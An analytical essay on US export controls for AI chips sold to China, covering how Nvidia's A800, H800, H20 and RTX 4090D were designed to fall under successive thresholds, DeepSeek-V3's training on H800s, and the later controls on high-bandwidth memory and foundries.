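Published figures for the H800's link speed vary. Nvidia would not say how the chip differed from the H100, but a source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that its transfer rate was about half the H100's, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban* (2023). Tom's Hardware concluded that the H800 must have 300 gigabytes per second, and CSIS gives the same number. Tom's Hardware had apparently halved the 600 gigabytes per second of the H100's plug-in card rather than the 900 of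 the standard server version.

The H800 can exchange data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, according to the data sheets. For the plug-in versions, the dealer Integral System lists 600 gigabytes per second for the H100 and 400 for the H800. For the server version, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers who trained a model on these chips, describes a reduction from 900 to 400. That is 200 in each direction, of which the engineers could use about 160 in practice.

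The H800 also lost nearly all of its 64-bit performance, which fell from 51 trillion operations per second to 0.8 on the plug-in card. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the regulations too. The cut can't have been necessary for 3A090, which multiplied a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation and counted only the highest result. At 64 bits, the result was only 51 × 64, or 3,264, which was below the threshold. The separate control on supercomputers is the more likely reason, because scientists use 64-bit arithmetic to simulate things like nuclear explosions, while AI training hardly uses it.

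### What the slower links cost a buyer

How much a buyer loses depends on how much of the training time the chips spend communicating. Suppose that each step of a training run takes one second on A100s, and that the chips calculate for 0.9 seconds and then exchange data for 0.1. On A800s, the calculation takes just as long. The exchange takes 1.5 times as long, because 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5. The step now lasts

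0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05 seconds,

which is 5% longer. A buyer who wants to finish on the same day needs roughly 5% more chips.

More generally, if communication takes up a share *c* of the step and becomes *r* times as long, the step gets longer by a fraction *c* × (*r* − 1). For the server version of the H800, *r* is 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25.

| Share of the step spent communicating | Longer step, A800 instead of A100 | Longer step, H800 instead of H100 |
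|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 62.5% |

The restriction is a minor problem at the top of the table but a serious one at the bottom. The latter would be consistent with the view of Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, who told Reuters that the A800 was a significant downgrade for data centres with thousands of chips. But two assumptions in the calculation exaggerate the loss. The first is that all communication runs over the slowed links, whereas in a large cluster much of it goes through network cards that the rule did not affect. The second is that the chips stop computing while they communicate. If programmers can arrange for both to happen at once, the slower links cause no delay until communication takes longer than computation.

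The formula also implies that H800s would need at most 2.25 times as long as H100s, even if the chips did nothing except communicate over NVLink. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, once said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* treats this widely repeated figure as the penalty for using H800s. The slower links can't explain a factor of four, and they could explain a factor of two only in a very badly organised training run, so Liang's estimate must include other disadvantages.

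### Why products gather just below a line

The sales Nvidia stood to lose made a chip like the A800 almost inevitable. In August 2022, the company estimated that $400 million in quarterly sales was at stake (Fortune, 2023). If the A800 was 5% less useful than the A100 and Nvidia cut the price by 5% to compensate, it would lose $20 million a quarter, compared with the full $400 million if it offered only the A100.

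A threshold creates this choice because the seller's income from China drops to zero there, while the chip's value to the buyer changes only gradually. A seller earns nothing in China from a chip at 601 gigabytes per second but nearly the full price from one at 599. Lowering the speed much further makes the chip worse and brings no further legal benefit. So the most profitable chip is usually a little below the threshold, wherever the regulator sets it.

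Nvidia may not have had to discount the A800, an A100 with slower links, because it was still much better than the alternatives. A Chinese company that turned it down could fall back on Nvidia's older V100 or on another maker's older chips. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, could no longer sell its MI250 in China but believed that the older MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

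A test with two conditions also lets the manufacturer choose which property to give up. Getting the H100 below 4,800 would have meant giving up 70% of its processing performance, which buyers care about most, so slowing its links was a much smaller sacrifice. The A100 was only a few per cent over the processing limit when BIS published the rule. Switching off 5 of its 108 blocks of arithmetic circuits would have brought it down to about 4,760, and it could then have legally kept its full link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links instead, perhaps because it wanted one approach for both chips.

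The government can't easily keep up with modified chips. A company can change fuse settings in weeks, but BIS has to notice the product, work out how much it matters, persuade other agencies, and write a new definition that does not catch thousands of unrelated chips.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best-documented use of the H800 is the training of DeepSeek-V3, a language model that performed about as well as the leading American models of mid-2024. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 2,048 H800s, in 256 servers of eight. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

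DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of the weights belong to "experts", small sub-networks that specialise in different material. In each layer that has experts, the model uses 8 of the 256 for every token. This saves a lot of arithmetic but creates a lot of traffic, because the experts are spread across 64 chips in eight servers and each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as calculation, which matches the last row of the table above, where slow links reduce performance most.

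DeepSeek's engineers first reduced the time chips spent waiting for data. They wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds small batches of data into the chain of chips from both ends, so that a chip can calculate with one batch while it waits for data from another. When communication and calculation take equally long and overlap completely, a step takes half as long as it would if one followed the other. DeepSeek reports that the overlap was nearly complete.

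DeepSeek's engineers also reduced the traffic. Without a limit, the model might send a token to experts in eight different servers, crossing the slow network eight times. They limited each token to four servers. The token crosses the network once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. Even at the H800's reduced speed, NVLink was about three times as fast as the network, so this forwarding took no extra time. The engineers also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the data sent in that direction.

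Many companies split each large matrix over several chips, which then have to exchange partial results constantly. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided this in training because it was inefficient on the H800's links. The team therefore had to save memory in other ways, for instance by calculating some intermediate results twice instead of storing them. They also did most of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which is faster than 16-bit. In tests on smaller models, the error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

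This workaround tied up as many as 20 of the H800's 132 blocks of arithmetic circuits, about 15%, in moving data instead of calculating. It also required programming that few teams could have done. DeepSeek may have had help. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had given the company extensive technical support in getting high performance out of its H800s, according to MeriTalk.

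Only some of these methods are responses to the export rule. The limit of four servers per token compensates for slow network cards, which owners of H100s also have. The decision not to split matrices is the clearest response to the H800's slower NVLink. An H100 would have given the engineers more than twice the bandwidth inside each server and saved them some of the work.

Allen considered whether DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s as it said, since admitting to H100s would have meant admitting to illegal purchases. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company and its parent had about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. Allen still found the company's account credible. The training methods are the ones an engineer would choose for chips with limited links between them, and at the least they show that H800s were enough to train such a model. The rule seems to have had more effect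 on the size of the cluster. Zhao and colleagues designed a network for up to 16,384 chips and write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000.

### From December 2022 to October 2023

Former officials told Allen that the government understood by December 2022, a month after the A800 became public, that sales of the A800 and the coming H800 would defeat the purpose of the rule. BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023, about ten months later. It dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test and explained, as Export Compliance Daily reported, that chips below the old limits were still useful for training.

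BIS could legally have acted sooner. It had put the October 2022 rule into effect before collecting public comments, which it accepted until December 12, and it could have corrected the rule the same way. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a control threshold to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". BIS had taken much longer than that to control the A800 and H800.

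Nobody outside Nvidia knows exactly how many A800s and H800s went to China in the meantime. In *Wafer Wars*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Allen used Nvidia's accounts, which report revenue by the customer's billing address. Revenue from China and Hong Kong was $0.95 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023, then $1.59 billion, $2.74 billion and $4.03 billion in the next three. The total of $9.3 billion includes gaming cards and other products that few people use for AI.

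The two estimates are roughly consistent. If half of the $9.3 billion paid for A800s and H800s, then 200,000 to 400,000 chips would have cost between $12,000 and $23,000 each, a believable price for this class of product. The half is a guess, but the drop in the next quarter gives it some support. Nvidia's revenue from China fell from $4.03 billion to $1.95 billion once the new thresholds applied, though some of that drop probably came from customers who had ordered early because they expected a ban.

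Nvidia's business in China grew about as fast as its business elsewhere while the first rule was in force. Customers there accounted for 19% of its revenue in the quarter before the A800 went on general sale and 22% a year later. Allen cites reporting by the news site The Information that there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling in this period, since buyers could legally get chips that were nearly as good.

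The new thresholds stopped further sales but did not affect the chips already in Chinese data centres. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, fourteen months after BIS banned the H800. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, at most about 1% of those Nvidia sold, assuming it sold at least 200,000.

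## October 2023: new thresholds, the H20 and the RTX 4090D

On October 17, 2023, BIS replaced the interconnect test with limits on performance density and kept the limit of 4,800 on TPP. Within weeks Nvidia had new chips for China. The best of them, the H20, has about 15% of the H100's processing performance but more memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training models but very good for running them.

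### Two tiers

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds. The new version of 3A090 lists four combinations and covers any chip that meets at least one of them.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Sale of a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
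| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

The lower tier covers chips that BIS considered less powerful but still good enough for a well-funded buyer to train large AI systems. These chips also need a licence, but the Notified Advanced Computing exception lets a seller ship them to China without one after notifying BIS of the order and giving officials time to assess the risk. The exception requires a written purchase order and excludes military buyers.

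With the interconnect test gone, Nvidia no longer had a reason to slow the links between chips, and it gave the H20 the same 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth as the H100, more than twice that of the H800.

### What performance density was meant to stop

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had kept only the TPP limit, designers could have avoided it by making smaller chips. If an H100 were divided into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, but together they would have the processing performance of the original. BIS said it introduced the new measure to stop buyers from combining many small data-centre chips into something as powerful as a restricted one.

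Dividing a chip into smaller ones does not change its performance density, because processing performance and area shrink together. A quarter of an H100 still has a density of 19.4, far above the 5.92 threshold, so it stays in the upper tier. The pieces avoid the controls only if each has a TPP below 1,600, where density no longer matters. A designer would have to divide an H100 into ten pieces, each with a TPP of 1,583. The designer couldn't put them back into one package, because a chip's TPP includes all its processing units, so the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

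*All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans 2023), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that BIS put the upper density limit just below the A100's 6.04. It also calculates that the new density measure catches Google's TPU v4, which has a density of 7.81 but a TPP of only 4,400, and that the rule covers AMD's MI250, with a density of 3.76, because its TPP is 5,792.

The density limits also set a minimum chip size. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 avoids both tiers only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon (2,400 ÷ 1.6). The largest die that current lithography machines can print in one piece is a little under 860 square millimetres. For a single-die chip, the TPP ceiling for free sale to China was therefore 2,400 rather than the better-known 4,800. A company could go higher by joining two dies of the H100's size, but only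 to about 2,600, doubling the silicon for a gain of less than 10%.

### Three chips under three lines

A week after BIS released the rule, Patel and colleagues said Nvidia could not design another chip for China. They expected the density limit to push the company back to the level of the 2017 V100, and said adding blank silicon would not help because the rule accounted for it. Sixteen days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) revealed the H20, L20 and L2 in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. Nvidia already had samples and planned to start mass production within a month.

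The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore

148 × 16 = 2,368,

which is 1.3% below 2,400. Nvidia makes it from the same silicon as the H100, with a die of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

The H20's TPP is below the thresholds in the first and third rows of the table, and its performance density is below those in the second and fourth, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence or a notice to BIS.

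The prediction failed because the rule counts the whole area of a modern die, including circuits that do little or nothing. It excludes silicon made with planar transistors, so adding cheap filler of that kind does not lower a chip's performance density. For the H20, Nvidia kept the H100's large die and cut its arithmetic performance by 85%, which lowered the density from 19.4 to 2.9. Much of the die's capability goes unused, yet the H20 costs about as much to manufacture as an H100, and Nvidia sold it for less than half the price.

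The other two chips fall just below different thresholds. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,912 and a density of 3.14, below the limit of 3.2 that applies at that TPP. The L2 has a TPP of about 1,544, and no density limit applies below 1,600.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Status from October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Upper tier |
| L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Lower tier |
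| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free |
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Free |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Free |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Free |

Patel and colleagues were nearly right about the level of performance. The H20 has only 18% more TPP than the V100, which was six years old by then. But they missed how useful a chip with so little processing power could be if it had fast, modern memory.

### The RTX 4090D and the marketing test

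A chip that is not designed or marketed for data centres, such as a gaming chip, stays outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. At 4,800 or more, it falls into the upper tier, but the seller can use the notification exception. BIS wrote that it did not want the new thresholds to catch more and more consumer chips over time.

Nvidia's best gaming card was already over the line. The RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 5,285. Tom's Hardware's *Leaker says Nvidia's RTX 4090D to use hamstrung GPU variant* explained that Nvidia had to take off roughly 10% and could not do so by slowing the AI arithmetic alone, because the circuits for it come in fixed numbers with the rest of each block. The RTX 4090D, a version for China, has 114 of these blocks instead of 128. That gives

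5,285 × 114 ÷ 128 = 4,707,

about 2% below the limit. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China*, the card cost 12,999 yuan, or $1,828, and a data centre that wanted the lost performance back could simply buy about 12% more cards.

The RTX 4090D's legal status depends heavily on how Nvidia markets it. Its die is about 608 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 7.7, enough to put it in the upper tier if it were marketed for data centres. The L40 uses the same silicon and has a TPP nearly 40% lower, but it needs advance notice because it is a data-centre product. A buyer can still put the 4090D into servers. The practical obstacles are its 24 gigabytes of memory and its lack of fast links to other chips, neither of which the rule measures.

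Nvidia did this again with the next generation. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* lists 3,352 trillion AI operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 for the Chinese version, with almost everything else unchanged. These are 4-bit operations on sparse matrices, so the rule counts half of them, and the Chinese card's TPP is 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750. The cut grew from 11% to 29% because the limit had stayed at 4,800 while chips improved.

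### Why the H20 is a weak chip for training

Training depends mainly on processing performance, and it takes about 6.7 H20s to match one H100 on that measure (15,832 ÷ 2,368). DeepSeek's 57-day training run on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, would have taken about 380 days on the same number of H20s. DeepSeek would have needed roughly 13,700 H20s to finish in 57 days.

That would have been expensive but possible. The research group Epoch AI estimates that an H800 cost $25,000 to $35,000 and an H20 around $12,000 in 2024. At those prices, the H20s would have cost about $164 million, compared with $61 million for the H800s, before counting the extra servers, buildings and electricity. The calculation assumes that both chips reach the same share of their peak speed. The H20 would probably reach a somewhat higher share, because it has faster links and much more memory bandwidth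 for each operation it performs. DeepSeek's engineers would also have had less need to use arithmetic circuits for moving data.

Because of the 2023 rule, training took about two or three times as many chips, but it was still possible. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s.

The H20's disadvantage grows every year because the export limit is fixed. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared it with the B300, Nvidia's most powerful chip of 2025, and found that the B300's TPP was 23.6 times as high. Part of that difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 lacks. At 8 bits, the B300's advantage is about 15-fold. The B300 has only about twice the H20's memory bandwidth.

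### Why it is a strong chip for running models

Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, and a single user who is waiting for an answer. The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory for every token. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 reads 3,350, so the highest possible speeds are

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens per second
H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens per second.

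The H20 generates tokens 19% faster than the H100, despite being the weaker chip in peak arithmetic. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. At 57 tokens per second, the H20 uses less than 3% of its peak of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while the H100 uses about 0.3% of its peak. The arithmetic capacity Nvidia removed would therefore have gone unused when serving a single user.

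The best-known claim about the H20 probably comes from its memory bandwidth. Patel, Nishball and Xie reported that it was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, which almost exactly matches its advantage in memory bandwidth. The claim holds for generating answers when memory bandwidth is the limit, but not for all inference.

Real chips are also slower than this arithmetic suggests. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measured single-user speeds on four Nvidia chips. The H100 typically reached only about a quarter of the speed its memory would allow, while the much slower L4 reached about 70% of its own limit. As memory gets faster, other delays take up a larger share of the time. Those delays should matter less for a model with 70 billion weights, which takes longer to read, but they will probably keep the H20's extra bandwidth from bringing the full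 19% increase in speed.

Processing performance, however, limits how fast a chip can read the prompt. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the H100 needs at least 0.7 seconds and the H20 needs 4.7. The H100 is therefore better for summarizing a long report in one line. With these figures, the H20 finishes first only when the answer is longer than about an eighth of the prompt. Models that reason at length before they reply often write that much.

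### With many users at once

Because these chips are expensive, operators usually serve many users each time the chip reads the model's weights, which is called batching. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how batching shifts the bottleneck from memory bandwidth towards arithmetic. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit much sooner.

The point where one limit takes over from the other is the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives about 74 operations per byte for the H20 and 590 for the H100. With one-byte weights, each user adds two operations for every byte read. The H20 therefore runs out of arithmetic at 37 users and the H100 at about 295. For the model with 70 billion weights, the upper limits are:

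| Users at once | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 16 | 914 | 766 |
| 37 | 2,114 | 1,771 |
| 64 | 2,114 | 3,063 |
| 128 | 2,114 | 6,126 |
| 300 | 2,114 | 14,136 |

The H100 overtakes at about 44 users. At 300, it produces nearly seven times as much, which is the full difference in processing performance.

Two things help the H20 in practice. The table leaves out the data that a model stores about each conversation. The chip has to reread this data for every token, and users can't share it. In a model like Meta's Llama 3 70B, it comes to about 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. On a server with eight chips, reading it moves the crossover from 44 users to well over 100. The H20 also has more memory to hold this data, 96 gigabytes against the H100's 80.

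Models built like DeepSeek-V3 also help the H20, because an average expert processes only one token in 32 (8 ÷ 256). An operator would need about 1,200 users before each expert had the 37 tokens needed to use all of the H20's arithmetic capacity. *Think Before You Grid-Search*, which studies a DeepSeek model on 16 H20s, similarly concludes that at realistic numbers of users, memory still limits the writing of answers and the H20's reduced arithmetic capacity makes little difference. The paper rates the chip as weak at reading prompts, but an operator who also owns chips with more arithmetic capacity can use those to read prompts and the H20s to write answers.

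### How many Nvidia sold

The H20 first shipped in February 2024. By July, analysts expected Nvidia to deliver more than a million that year at $12,000 to $13,000 each, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia set to make 12bn from AI chip sales in China* (2024). That would bring in about $12 billion, more than the $10.3 billion Nvidia earned from its whole Chinese business, including gaming cards, in the year to January 2024. Epoch AI cites a February 2025 Reuters report that also estimated about a million chips and over $12 billion for the full year.

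Nvidia's accounts make these figures plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 brought in about 13% of the company's revenue from AI computing, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. That comes to $13.3 billion, or about 1.1 million chips at $12,200 each. This check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI bases the 13% partly on China's share of total revenue. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well* estimated that H20 sales were growing by 50% a quarter, twice as fast as H100 sales. The same article mentions tens of billions of dollars in H20 revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the other estimates for 2024.

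TechPowerUp gives Huawei's Ascend 910B, a domestic alternative, a TPP of over 5,000, more than twice the H20's. But Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the H20 was "a decent bit ahead" in practice because of its memory. Most Chinese AI companies had also written their programs for Nvidia's software, and Huawei was struggling to make enough chips. Patel expected it to sell about 550,000. If both sales forecasts were right, Huawei's chips added slightly more raw processing performance to China's total that year than the H20s did, even though Nvidia sold twice as many.

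The new thresholds reduced what Nvidia could supply for training. A million H20s have the combined processing performance of about 150,000 H800s, and Nvidia had probably sold more A800s and H800s than that in the year before. But a million H20s generate answers at least as well as a million H100s when memory is the limit. How much a buyer lost under the 2023 rule therefore depended almost entirely on whether it wanted to train models or run them.

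### Raimondo's warning

On November 6, 2023, three days before the H20 became public, Goujon and Kleinhans summed up the new rule's message to chipmakers as "don't even bother" designing powerful chips for China. "The rules will catch up," they wrote. Nvidia and Intel had released weaker versions of their AI chips after the first rule, and BIS had now banned those too. AMD had been considering weaker versions of its own chips and had to drop the idea. In Goujon and Kleinhans's view, any company that designed a chip just below the new thresholds had to expect that BIS might move the thresholds again.

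On December 2, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a threshold, she would control it the very next day. Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, reports that she also asked Congress for more money because BIS had a budget of $200 million, "the cost of a few fighter jets".

Raimondo also wanted to change how export controls worked. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023), she named Nvidia as an example of a company that designed chips to fall just below the threshold, and she admitted that export controls had traditionally worked that way. She proposed a continuing dialogue in which government engineers would tell companies what China must not be able to do, instead of giving them a threshold to stay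 under. Nvidia replied that it was following "the government's clear guidelines" and working on data-centre products that complied with them.

The two positions are hard to reconcile. A seller can check a chip against a numerical limit before spending money on it, but cannot check it against an official's intention. However, a company that knows the limit will design chips to fall just within it, as Nvidia had now done twice.

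Raimondo's threat did not stop the H20, which remained legal for another 16 months, until the government restricted it in April 2025 (and later reversed that decision). The threat would have worked only if Nvidia had expected a ban before it could earn back its costs. Those costs were low because the H20 reuses the H100's silicon, software and packaging. The chip brought in over $12 billion in 2024 and, by Epoch AI's figures, another $4.6 billion in the spring of 2025. A threat of future restrictions does little to deter a company that can earn that much before they take effect.

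BIS also had no easy way to respond immediately. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall below every threshold, so restricting it would have required either a lower TPP limit, which would have also covered older chips like the V100, or a limit on something the rule did not yet measure.

### The case for restricting the H20

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued for the latter in the spring of 2025. By then, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, which would more than double the number in China.

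IFP's main argument is that running models has become part of building them. When BIS wrote its thresholds, developers spent most of their computing power on training in the narrow sense. They now also use models to generate large amounts of text for training other models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, so much of the work is generating answers. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers when they can generate more text before they reply. A chip with fast memory is well suited to generating all this text.

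IFP also thought the order was probably already illegal under the separate end-use control on supercomputers. It calculated that a Chinese company could put at most about 2,700 H20s in one facility without breaking that rule. To comply, the three buyers would have needed around 500 separate data centres for 1.3 million chips, which made little sense for companies that gain so much from large clusters. This evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Repeating DeepSeek's training run in the same time would take a cluster of 13,700 H20s, about five times IFP's limit.

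For the longer term, IFP proposed that BIS either add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and density, or restrict data-centre chips containing high-bandwidth memory of a kind it already controls when sold separately. Under the existing rules, a Chinese company could buy an H20 containing memory that it could not freely buy on its own.

IFP exaggerates the danger with some of its numbers. It describes the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster, which is true of the number of chips. But in processing performance, 1.3 million H20s equal about 194,000 H100s, so for training they would amount to roughly one Colossus, spread over three companies. The sixfold comparison is fair only for work limited by memory.

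IFP's argument about supply is harder to dismiss. Nvidia could sell every chip it could get made, so each H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have gone to a more powerful chip for an American or allied buyer. The H20 uses that capacity especially poorly because it takes as much advanced silicon as an H100 but leaves most of the silicon's arithmetic capability unused.

Nvidia answered critics of its China chips by saying that the chips were legal and that restrictions help its competitors. It had warned since 2022 that Chinese customers would turn to suppliers such as Huawei, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in May 2024 that the Chinese market had become "a lot more competitive" because of the limits on Nvidia's technology. IFP replied that Huawei could not fill the gap. It put Huawei's newer Ascend 910C at about 60% of the H100's performance in running models and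 estimated that Huawei had parts for only about a million of them. IFP's figures cover what Chinese companies could buy in 2025, but Nvidia's warning was about later years, when Huawei would have had the orders and revenue that previously went to the H20.

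## Controls on memory and foundries, and China's own chips

IFP argued that Huawei could not fill the gap left by the H20, citing mainly a shortage of parts. An AI chip needs a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2024 Huawei was getting large amounts of both from abroad. BIS restricted the memory in December 2024 and tightened the rules for foundries six weeks later. Since then, the supply of Chinese substitutes has depended mostly on how much memory Huawei can get.

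### The control on high-bandwidth memory

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to 3A090 as a separate item. Exporting this memory to China requires a licence if its bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM2E, a generation from around 2020, transfers about 460 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 4.2. The memory used in phones and laptops stays well below 1.

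This threshold is harder to design around than the ones for AI chips because the gap between the two kinds of memory is wide. Even at half its normal speed, the HBM2E stack would be over the limit. But the control covers only memory sold separately, not the HBM inside an H20.

Some chip designers outside China have their products packaged there, so BIS created a licence exception for HBM on its way to a packaging site. The seller must ship the HBM directly to the site and, at many sites, count the stacks in the finished chips that come back. If that count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the seller has to find out why before shipping more.

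BIS also restricted some of the machines used to make HBM. Thousands of tiny vertical wires connect the layers of an HBM stack, and the rule covers etching machines that can cut deep, narrow holes for these wires quickly and evenly. A related definition of advanced memory chips left out some of the chips it was meant to cover, because BIS had taken the numbers from a theoretical industry model. BIS corrected the numbers in January 2025 after comparing them with real chips.

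### Why memory limits output

The December rule gave sellers until the end of the month to comply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that Samsung sent 7 million stacks of HBM to China in that time. They put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At about eight stacks per chip, the December shipments would supply about 875,000 chips. Huawei made about 805,000 AI chips in 2025, so the delay gave it more than a year's supply.

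Once those stacks run out, Huawei depends on Chinese memory makers, above all CXMT, the country's largest. HBM is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has a 97% chance of working, only 78% of the stacks work (0.97⁸). In 2025, CXMT was already making large amounts of ordinary memory but very little HBM.

Logic dies were less of a problem by then. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading foundry, to have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Huawei needed at most 20,000 of them to get millions of dies. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made over 5 million with unlimited memory.

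That forecast of a collapse was wrong, partly because Huawei also found a substitute for HBM. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, half of them Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei got its earlier logic dies from TSMC, although US rules had barred the foundry from making chips for it since 2020. In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC-made die. The Chinese chip designer Sophgo had ordered dies that reportedly matched it. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* summarises a Reuters report that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. Heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* notes that Sophgo denies acting as an intermediary for Huawei.

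Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910 dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues put the figure at over 2.9 million. CSIS also found that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025).

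Huawei was still using this stock a year later. TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, along with parts from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

A 910C contains two of these dies and has a TPP of about 12,700, so each die has about 6,300. If all 2 million dies worked, their combined processing performance was more than five times that of the roughly one million H20s Nvidia sold in 2024. By this measure, the failure to check a foundry's customers mattered more than the H20, which received far more attention.

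### The foundry presumption

A foundry often can't tell what it is making. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chips with fewer transistors can also reach the thresholds in 3A090. A customer can also order a die below the limit and have another company package it with other dies into a more powerful chip. Contracts may forbid the foundry to study the design, and a chip's performance is hard to work out even from the design file.

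In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, BIS presumes that it is a data-centre chip in the upper tier of 3A090. The company can rebut this presumption in three ways:

- Trusted designer: BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as authorised because it is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no Chinese parent and lets the foundry report on its orders.
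- Packaging by the foundry: the foundry packages the chip itself outside China and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- Packaging by an approved company: one of 24 listed packaging companies makes the same attestation.

The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. The transistor limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. In 1991, an appendix to the National Academies' study had suggested scheduling such increases in advance, and BIS had finally done so.

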